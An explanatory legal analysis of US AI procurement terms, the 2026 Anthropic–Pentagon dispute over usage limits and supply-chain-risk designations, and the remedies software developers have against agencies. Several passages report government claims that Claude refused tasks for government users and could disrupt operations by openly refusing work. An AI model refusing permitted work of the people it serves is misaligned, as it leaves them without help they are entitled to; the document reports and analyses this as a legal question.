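### What an other transaction agreement changes

These defaults apply to procurement contracts. In an other transaction agreement, such as Anthropic's of July 2025, the two sides negotiate the terms themselves. The developer cannot count on the rule that commercial software comes with its usual licence, or on the ban on agencies demanding extra rights, and paying for development does not automatically give the agency broader rights. An agency could fund an entire fine-tuned model and get only permission to run it, or it could negotiate for the full weights file and the right to retrain the model.

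Leaving ownership unaddressed is riskier in such an agreement than in an ordinary contract, where standard clauses would apply. Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that the government has used Anthropic's models to create custom models for national-security customers. If the agreement behind that work does not cover ownership, the parties might have to argue from general contract law about who can keep the custom models. It is not clear what the July 2025 agreements provide.

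Negotiated terms remain in force until both sides agree to change them or one side ends the contract. The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts therefore conflicted with Anthropic's existing contract.

### The General Services Administration's draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, circulated a first draft of a standard clause for AI contracts in January 2026 and another in March, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The clause could also affect the Pentagon, because the DFARS rules on commercial software do not cover software the Pentagon buys through GSA's schedules, which are standing contracts that agencies can order from.

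GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the developer. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the developer's "discretionary policies", a phrase the draft does not define.

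GSA added that this did not require retraining a model or altering its weights. Refusals trained into the model would therefore probably have stayed in place, but the developer would have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy. That would have removed the safeguards a developer can adjust most easily and kept the trained refusals, which make crude mistakes.

Under the draft, the government would have owned all "custom developments", including models fine-tuned for it under the contract. The developer would have kept the base model, but it could not have reused the custom version for other customers and would have had to delete its copies when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. The government would therefore have owned a fine-tuned model that contained the developer's base model, but its licence to use the base model would have ended with the contract.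 The draft also did not require the developer to hand over the weights, since the government would have used the system through "agreed-upon methods".

The draft would have let an agency and a contractor agree to change the licence, refusal and ownership terms for a particular order, so it is less rigid than it looks. But a small supplier would have had little chance of persuading a large agency to give up those terms.

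The draft drew criticism. Baker Botts, a law firm, concluded that it would override vendors' safety policies. Its example was a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and would have had to vouch for an AI supplier whose standard terms it could not negotiate. *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, expressed "grave concerns". By then, GSA had postponed the clause to a later update of its schedule contracts, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported.

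GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June that changed the licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government could use the model only for the purposes and work defined in the contract, and only with its commercially available features. The contractor would keep the base model and would not have to disclose its source code, weights or trade secrets. The summary does not mention a ban on refusals. These licence terms matter more for control over a model than the clause's new title, which refers to safeguarding data within large language models rather than safeguarding AI systems. Venable (2026), another law firm, considered that shift in the title perhaps the most notable change.

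PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted GSA to narrow the terms on who owns data and intellectual property. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) warned that the language remained too broad and could discourage contractors from using AI.

Comments closed on 3 August 2026, and no final clause appears to have followed. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) left open whether the agency would act through formal rulemaking, a deviation or both. A deviation would let contracting officers use the clause before a formal rule existed, as Pentagon contracting officers already do with the department's rewritten data-rights rules.

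## What happened when usage limits met a demand for any lawful use?

The Pentagon can reject a developer's usage limits by buying another model. In 2026 it went further and excluded Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits, from its supply chain under two different statutes. A federal court in California struck down one exclusion in August. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September, and that exclusion alone is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work.

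### From talks to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

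The dispute was only about uses that the law permits and Anthropic did not, since neither side proposed to allow illegal ones. Amodei defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He defended the weapons ban by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models might eventually resolve the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance.

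Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. In January Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

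On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. An exception for Anthropic would now have contradicted Hegseth's order, which probably left Michael less room to compromise.

A military operation added to the distrust. Michael declared that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a conversation with a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. According to RedState, Anthropic filed press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The California court could not tell whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or the ethics of the operation. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done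 to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it.

By February both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and newspapers quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that its models were insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot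 in good conscience" agree.

### The orders and the designations

On 27 February, President Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his order would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

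The formal steps came afterwards. Michael wrote his memo on the risks of Claude on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic told the California court it estimated that the orders, if they stood, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It also said that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts, and that one partner had switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The government replied with articles about Anthropic's revenue growth in the following months, but the court gave them little weight because it had suspended the orders by then.

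### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised such concerns. Days later, OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" with some added limits. OpenAI says it controls the runtime safeguards.

Google and xAI probably accepted the "any lawful use" clause, but the evidence is indirect. The Pentagon made "all lawful uses" a condition of putting Claude on GenAI.mil, where both companies' models now run. Their agreements for classified networks came in May, months after Hegseth had ordered the clause into every AI contract. The government had released neither agreement by September 2026. OpenAI accepted the phrase and still negotiated restrictions around it, so Google and xAI may have done the same.

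A group of OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Hegseth relied on two laws, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41. Section 3252 dates from the early 2010s, and Lawfare traces it to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service got into classified Pentagon networks through malware on a USB drive. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and agency heads in general can use it. The two laws' definitions are similar but differ in a few important words.

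| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" the product |
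| Notice to the supplier | Not among the listed steps, though Congress must be told | Required, with a chance to respond, but an agency can delay it in an emergency |
| Which court ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result for this designation | Unlawful | Upheld |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

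Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March because a supplier can challenge a section 4713 exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic could therefore win one case and still be excluded.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders on 26 March and ruled on the merits on 27 August. Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A company claiming retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

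Lin found direct evidence of motive in what officials wrote. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this for several reasons. Anthropic had kept usage limits during two years when officials praised its work and gave it a high security clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the talks became public. The government's lawyers also now argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, so accepting the clause would not have removed the supposed risk.

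That last reason is weaker than it looks, because Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by signing. The timing is also ambiguous. Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both the refusal and the public criticism, so an order issued the next day could have been a response to either.

The breadth of the orders is better evidence of punishment. Officials who only wanted a model without limits could have ended the contract and bought one elsewhere. They did not need to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude, or forbid military contractors from buying it for unrelated work. Lin also found that officials did not act as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon, and Michael was close to a deal with the company the day after the designation. By April the White House was discussing how to work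 with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding security flaws.

Lin also ruled against the government on the statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises her decision as holding that a company that enforces its contract terms in good faith is not an "adversary" engaged in sabotage or subversion. The Pentagon also conceded procedural errors. Neither Michael's memo nor Hegseth's letters to Congress explained which less intrusive measures the department had considered. Section 3252 did not let Hegseth bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

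She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting before the company could respond. A hearing might well have made a difference, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to running models.

Anthropic won only in part, because Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

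Thayer, whose institute backs the Pentagon, accepts Lin's point that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. He objects that she gave too little weight to what the department must be able to demand from a supplier its missions depend on. Her ruling does leave this out. She asked whether the government had good grounds to fear sabotage, but a model could also disrupt an operation by openly refusing a task.

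### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit showed early that it would defer more to the department. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to a published summary of the case, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* that, at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

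Katsas wrote the opinion of 25 September, which Rao joined. He started from the word "manipulate", reasoning that Anthropic deliberately manipulates the design and operation of its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. He called this a "certainty" rather than a mere risk, as quoted by RedState. According to the Associated Press, he had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions", but he held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

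The D.C. Circuit then found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a risk. Claude had refused tasks for government users, and the argument over the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether the model would work when they needed it.

The wording of section 4713 gives Katsas a respectable argument. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, and it wrote "any person" when it could easily have copied the older law's definition, which uses "an adversary".

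Anthropic's reading also has some support. The list opens with sabotage and malicious functions, and when a list ends with "or otherwise", readers usually expect the last item to resemble the others. If it doesn't have to, the definition covers many honest businesses. A software company that disables a program when the licence expires is deliberately denying a function to its customer, and so is a phone maker that blocks unapproved apps. An agency would still have to find that excluding such a supplier was necessary for national security, but judges rarely second-guess such findings, and the majority did not here.

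The majority's use of the facts is harder to defend. The two bans Hegseth wanted removed were purely contractual. If Anthropic had deleted both from its usage policy on 27 February, the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems would still have answered and refused the same prompts. The refusals Katsas cited came from training, which the "all lawful uses" clause would not have changed.

To connect the two, the majority had to predict that a company that insists on its limits might train its next model to enforce them. Anthropic does train values into Claude, so the prediction is plausible. However, the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to deploy it. An openly trained refusal to help with autonomous weapons would probably show up in those tests, and the department could then keep the old model or buy another. Testing cannot cover every prompt, so some risk remains. But every developer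 that trains its models to refuse some requests poses the same risk, including OpenAI, which promised the Pentagon models with safety training.

The majority dealt briefly with the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards, which section 4713 allows in an emergency. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon claimed an urgent danger while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. On speech, the majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting stricter AI regulation.

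Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. She seems to have disagreed about the definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the published summary of the D.C. Circuit case, she argued that Anthropic did meet that definition, but a judge who thought so would have had little reason to dissent on that point. The summary is most likely missing the word "not".

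### Can both rulings be right?

The D.C. Circuit and California rulings can both stand under the statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the result in California, because a company can manipulate its product in Judge Katsas's broad sense of the word without being an adversary who subverts a system.

The rulings are much harder to reconcile on the government's motives. Lin described Anthropic's protected speech as its public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, while Katsas described it as support for AI regulation. Katsas's description made it easy to conclude that the speech had nothing to do with the exclusion, since Anthropic had supported regulation for years without losing its contracts. Lin's description fits the documents better, because Michael complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press during the negotiations.

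Lin reviewed the social media posts, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, all of which went well beyond a procurement decision, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion. But the Pentagon's reasons for that exclusion also came largely from Michael's memo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). If his complaints about the press were evidence of retaliation in Lin's case, the D.C. Circuit should have explained why they did not matter.

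### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

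The petition still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

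In the California case, the government appealed the preliminary injunction in April, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Judge Lin has since made the injunction permanent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, reported no further action in her court.

### What a usage policy can now cost

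Neither court held that a developer's usage limits are unlawful or void, and both accepted that the Pentagon may decline to buy a model that comes with them. Even Lin's first injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department, which affects customers who never objected to the usage limits. National Law Review advises contractors to treat the order as an active compliance requirement. A contractor that is unsure where Claude is built into its tools may find it simplest to drop Claude everywhere. The Associated Press notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. But other agency heads could try to use section 4713 in the same way if they made the national-security findings.

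The ruling also makes it riskier for a developer to ask how a customer is using its model. A developer that cannot see the prompts can learn of a breach only from others, such as the partner that runs the platform. One executive's question to a vendor became evidence against Anthropic in both cases, and the D.C. Circuit relied on the dispute that followed. A cautious lawyer might now advise a developer not to ask, which would make its usage policy close to useless on a classified network.

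Michael has since objected to more than the two bans. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the Pentagon's own version of the policy reportedly allowed weapons development. He may have meant the standard terms, which would apply to contractors that buy Claude for themselves. If so, loosening the terms for the Pentagon alone would not satisfy him.

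Developers that accept the clause and rely on technical safeguards, as OpenAI says it has done, satisfy the customer for now but get no protection under section 4713 as Katsas reads it. A filter that blocks a prompt changes what the product does, so it fits his definition of manipulation better than a contract term does. OpenAI could face the same designation if its filters blocked something the Pentagon wanted.

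## What can a developer do in court if an agency exceeds its licence?

A developer that proves an agency exceeded its licence can win money, but it will rarely get a court order that makes the agency stop. The award can also be small. The US Navy infringed one company's copyright when it put the company's software on more than 429,000 computers, and it had to pay $154,400. A developer whose model runs on a classified network may never learn of the breach.

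No AI developer appears to have sued an agency for exceeding a model licence. Anthropic's two lawsuits contest its exclusion from government work, and the closest precedents involve ordinary software.

### Suing over the contract

Nobody can sue the US government for money unless Congress has consented. Congress consented for procurement contracts in the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. A developer with such a contract sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract. If the officer rejects the claim, the developer can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. The loser can then appeal to the Federal Circuit.

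Contract damages put the injured side where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. This works well when an agency runs more copies than it paid for, since the developer has lost the price of the extra copies. But damages are a poor remedy for breaches of a usage policy. If an agency pays $10 million a year for a model and uses it for forbidden surveillance, the developer still receives its $10 million. It may lose customers or staff when the misuse becomes public, but courts often consider such losses too speculative to compensate. The parties could agree in advance on a sum for each breach, though a court would enforce it only if it were a reasonable estimate of the harm rather than a penalty.

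A contractor can also ask a judge to interpret the contract. For a company like Anthropic, a ruling that the term "mass surveillance" covers a particular programme might be more useful than damages. But the judge may decline to rule if money would settle the dispute, and a ruling would not require the agency to end the programme.

The Act covers procurement contracts, so it probably does not apply to an other transaction agreement like the one Anthropic signed in July 2025. A developer with that kind of agreement would follow whatever dispute procedure it had negotiated, or try suing in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act, an older and broader law that allows suits on government contracts.

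### Developers that sold through a partner

A developer that supplied its model through a reseller or prime contractor may have no direct contract with the agency, which lawyers call a lack of privity. Without privity, the developer cannot bring a contract claim against the agency.

The Federal Circuit's *Avue Technologies Corporation v. HHS* (2024) made this obstacle a little smaller. Avue had licensed software to the Food and Drug Administration through a reseller with a GSA schedule contract. It argued that the agency's order incorporated its end-user licence, making Avue a party to a contract with the agency. A board of contract appeals dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The Federal Circuit revived it because Avue's argument was at least not frivolous, but did not decide whether the argument was right. Hogan Lovells' *Tech company that sells indirectly to government may proceed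 with breach claims* calls the decision an important development for companies that sell indirectly.

Anthropic could try Avue's argument if the Pentagon's orders to its platform partners incorporated the usage policy. Otherwise its contract claim would be against the partner.

A developer can sue a partner in an ordinary court and ask for an injunction as well as damages. However, the partner may have promised only to pass the policy on to its customer. A judge also has to consider the public interest before granting an injunction, and the government would probably argue that cutting off the model would endanger military operations.

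Under copyright law, when a contractor infringes while working for the government with the government's consent, the owner has to sue the United States rather than the contractor. Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* describes how the equivalent rule for patents protected the contractor AeroVironment in a dispute over NASA's Mars helicopter.

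### What the Navy paid for 429,567 copies

A copyright owner can sue the United States under section 1498(b) of title 28 without a contract with the agency. It has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims and can recover only "reasonable and entire compensation". The statute makes this the owner's exclusive remedy, so no judge can order the agency to delete its copies or stop using them.

Bitmanagement, a small German company, makes software for viewing three-dimensional graphics. According to the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the Navy bought 119 copies through an intermediary between 2006 and 2012, for $36,480 in total. In 2012 the two sides changed to a floating licence. The Navy could install the software on any number of computers, but only 20 people could use it at once.

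Bitmanagement had earlier controlled use with separate licence keys, according to the Court of Federal Claims' *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. USA* (2022). For the floating licence, it relied on a tracking program called Flexera. Each time someone opened the graphics software, Flexera was supposed to check how many people were already using it and refuse access if all the licences were in use. In 2013 the Navy began to install the software throughout its organisation, but Flexera did not work and nothing enforced the limit.

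Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and lost at trial in 2019. According to WilmerHale, Bitmanagement's law firm, the judge found that the Navy had an implied licence to make the copies. The Federal Circuit reversed the result in 2021. It agreed that there was an implied licence but held that the licence depended on the Navy using Flexera, so copying without Flexera was infringement.

The remaining dispute was about money. Bitmanagement wanted the price of a licence for each copy:

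429,567 copies × $200 = $85,913,400

The courts instead imagined a negotiation in 2013, just as the infringement began, and asked what licence the two sides would have agreed on. The usage logs suggested that the Navy needed 597 more licences for individual users. The trial court added 100 floating licences because both sides had hoped that more people would use the software once it was widely available:

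(597 × $200) + (100 × $350) = $154,400

The award comes to about 36 cents per copy. The trial court made it in November 2022 and Bitmanagement appealed the following February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bitmanagement Loses Bid to Boost Software Copyright Recovery* (2025). The Federal Circuit upheld the award on 7 January 2025, eight and a half years after Bitmanagement sued.

The imagined negotiation favours a powerful customer. In 2013 Bitmanagement's revenue was falling by about half each year, the Navy was one of its most important customers, and other buyers were considering a free alternative. The court concluded that the Navy would have had the stronger bargaining position. A frontier developer is in much better financial health, but it would still be negotiating with a customer that can buy from its competitors.

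Bitmanagement also made its case harder to win by asking only for payment per copy. The trial judge was attracted to the argument that the Navy had benefited from having the software ready on so many computers, but the company never put a price on that benefit.

### A bigger claim and a better settlement

A dispute between the Pentagon and the software company 4DD more closely resembles the case of a model on a classified network. 4DD's software, which connects medical databases, had built-in tools for detecting unauthorised copies. Enabling them would have created security risks for the government's networks, so the government monitored its own compliance, according to the Federal Circuit's decision in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026).

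The Pentagon had licensed one component of 4DD's software for 64 processor cores and another for 50 users. While adapting the software, the Pentagon's lead contractor made thousands of unauthorised copies by creating backups, cloning virtual computers and copying everything again for each new release. 4DD found out that the government had exceeded the licence and complained. In March 2015 they settled, and the government agreed to pay about $1.7 million for 168 extra cores.

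During those talks, a government official ordered staff to delete all the copies at a test centre that the government had not acknowledged to 4DD. The trial court later found that the government had exceeded its licence by 290,334 cores, about 1,700 times the number in the settlement. The court drew conclusions against the government because of the missing evidence and ordered it to pay roughly $1.1 million in sanctions.

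4DD sought more than $5 billion and won about $12.7 million. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit set that award aside and told the trial court to reconsider it. The trial court had weakened 4DD's position in the imagined negotiation because the Pentagon later cancelled the project, which neither side could have foreseen. It had also awarded $150,000 based on the penalty for wilful infringement, which owners cannot collect from the government. The law firm Wiley, in *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026), expects that disregarding the cancellation could meaningfully raise the award, unless the other evidence supports the same result.

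The rule against punitive damages weakens the deterrent. An agency that deliberately exceeds its licence pays roughly what a court thinks the extra rights would have cost, and only if the developer finds out and sues.

Apptricity, a Texas company whose software tracks troops, goods and equipment, did much better by settling with the Army. The company said the Army had installed the software on about 100 servers and 9,000 devices without paying, according to Managing IP's *US government pays $50 million settlement for pirated software*. Apptricity learned of this in 2009, when an Army programme director said publicly that thousands of devices had the software. The company later announced a $50 million settlement, according to Heallen's *Army Pays Software Co. $50M To End Copyright Suit* (2013).

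| | Bitmanagement and the Navy | 4DD and the Pentagon | Apptricity and the Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use beyond the licence | 429,567 copies, little used | 290,334 cores and 171,421 user seats | About 100 servers and 9,000 devices, according to the company |
| Sum sought | $85.9 million | More than $5 billion | $224 million |
| Sum awarded or agreed | $154,400 | $12.7 million, since set aside | $50 million |
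| Share of the sum sought | 0.18% | 0.25% | 22% |
| Time since the suit began | 8.5 years | 11 years and continuing | About a year |

The $224 million figure comes from Time, and other reports give different amounts. The settlement also covered the Army's future use of the software, so only part of it was compensation for past use.

Apptricity probably got more because the Army depended on the software and wanted to keep it. The Pentagon had abandoned 4DD's product, and few people in the Navy had opened Bitmanagement's. The developer of a model that an agency uses every day would be in a position more like Apptricity's, as long as the agency could not easily switch to another model.

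Many suppliers never complain, which Breaking Defense's *Army borrowed logistics software pays $50M to Apptricity* (2013) attributes to fear of annoying the Pentagon, often their only customer. Frontier developers have many other customers, but Anthropic's exclusion gives them reason to be careful too.

### The price of a use that was never for sale

The software companies in these cases objected to the number of copies. Copyright law is less suited to enforcing a usage policy, because the developer objects to what the agency uses the model for.

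Breaking a condition of a licence can be copyright infringement, but breaking an ordinary promise in it is only a breach of contract. The Federal Circuit treated the Flexera requirement as a condition because Bitmanagement would not otherwise have let the Navy copy its product without limit. A developer that wants to sue under section 1498(b) over surveillance should therefore state in the licence that the agency may load and run the model only while it complies with the usage policy. If the licence merely says the customer "agrees not to" conduct surveillance, a court could read that as a promise.

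The developer would also need to establish that copyright protects its weights, which no court has settled. It would then need to identify an infringing copy. Courts can count loading the weights into a computer's memory as copying, but in 4DD's case the trial court valued copies in temporary memory at $0.

The imagined negotiation assumes that the owner was willing to sell, but Anthropic would have refused to license mass surveillance of Americans at any price, and the method has no obvious way to account for a refusal. The government could also point out that competitors sell their models for all lawful uses. In 4DD's case, the Federal Circuit allowed the trial court to consider a cheaper product that did some of the same things. If competitors charge nothing extra for permission to conduct lawful surveillance, a government expert could value that permission at zero.

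The developer's best reply would be that granting permission would have driven away customers and employees, so it would have demanded a price high enough to cover those losses. This argument is reasonable because the law bases compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. The developer would still need evidence of the size of those losses.

### Trade secrets and takings

The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data to evaluate competitors' products and to disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that this could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality.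 The Court did not stop the agency from using the data, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards.

A developer would have a good takings claim if an agency gave its weights to a competitor or published them, since disclosure could destroy most of their value. If the agency only uses its own copy for a forbidden purpose, the weights remain secret and the developer has lost no property. Courts also generally treat a dispute over a contractual promise as a contract case, even if the plaintiff calls it a taking.

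Under *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), a developer may be able to get an injunction in limited circumstances. Megapulse had supplied the Coast Guard with equipment for a radio navigation system and wanted to stop it from releasing technical data that Megapulse considered secret. The government argued that this was a contract dispute, which would have sent it to a court that could award only money. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It considered the source of the company's rights and the relief it wanted, and let the case proceed in an ordinary federal court because Megapulse relied on trade secret law rather than on its contract.

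A developer that found out in time could use the same argument to stop an agency from handing over the developer's weights. The argument would not help enforce a usage policy, because the right to keep a model out of surveillance programmes comes only from the contract. A court applying the *Megapulse* test would probably limit the developer to the contract route.

### Keeping the service running during a dispute

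Government contracts usually make it difficult for a supplier to suspend service when it thinks the customer has broken the agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 33 Protests, Disputes, and Appeals* includes an "obligation to continue performance", and the version in the Department of Energy's *RFO Part 33 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) keeps it.

The standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working while the two sides resolve a claim "arising under" the contract, meaning one for which the contract itself provides a remedy, such as a higher price for changed work. A claim that the agency broke the licence usually only "relates to" the contract, so the standard clause may not cover it. An agency that cannot risk an interruption can use an alternative version that covers both kinds of claim. Where only the standard clause applies, the contractor could argue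 that a serious breach by the agency freed it from its duties. If it stopped work and a court later disagreed, the contractor would be in breach.

For many commercial software purchases, the acquisition rules of GSA (2026) include a clause on unenforceable terms in commercial supplier agreements. In its established form, the clause bars a supplier from revoking or suspending the government's rights on its own unless the contract allows it. A supplier that believes the agency is in breach must pursue its claim through the legal process and keep performing the contract. GSA began reorganising its rules in *RGO-2026-01* (2026), which gives contracting officers some discretion over when to apply the changes, so the wording may differ between contracts.

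These rules mainly matter to a developer that runs its own safeguards or servers, since one that cannot reach its delivered copy could not shut it off anyway. OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon contract if the department broke the terms. Under an order with GSA's clause, a developer in that position might have to keep the service running while it disputed whether a breach had occurred. In an other transaction agreement, a developer could try to negotiate a right to suspend service.

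### Breaches that stay secret

Apptricity learned about the Army's extra copies because an official mentioned them in public. If a model runs on a classified network, an official who told the developer how the agency uses it would usually commit a crime, unless the developer's staff had the right clearance and a need to know. Even cleared staff could not put what they learned into an ordinary court complaint.

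The logs might not exist. The Navy had usage records for only two of the three years in dispute, and it had not tracked use of Bitmanagement's software outside one platform. For the missing year, the trial court used the highest annual figure it had, 224 users. The Federal Circuit accepted this, noting that courts should resolve doubts against an infringer whose records are inadequate. That principle helps a developer estimate how much an agency used its model, but user counts do not show what those users asked the model for.

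Section 1498(b) also generally bars an owner from recovering for infringement that took place more than three years before it sued. An agency could therefore run a secret programme for a decade and owe compensation for only the last three years.

Even if the developer learns enough to sue, the government can invoke the state-secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether to accept the claim. If the judge accepts the claim, the case continues without the evidence, or ends if the parties cannot litigate fairly without it.

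*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) concerned a contract for a stealth aircraft, the A-12, which the Navy had cancelled because the two companies building it were behind schedule. The companies said the government had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. They could not prove this without revealing military secrets, and the courts could not fairly judge the Navy's claim without hearing their defence. The Supreme Court therefore left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began. The Navy could not recover about $1.35 billion it had already paid, and the companies could not collect the further money they wanted.

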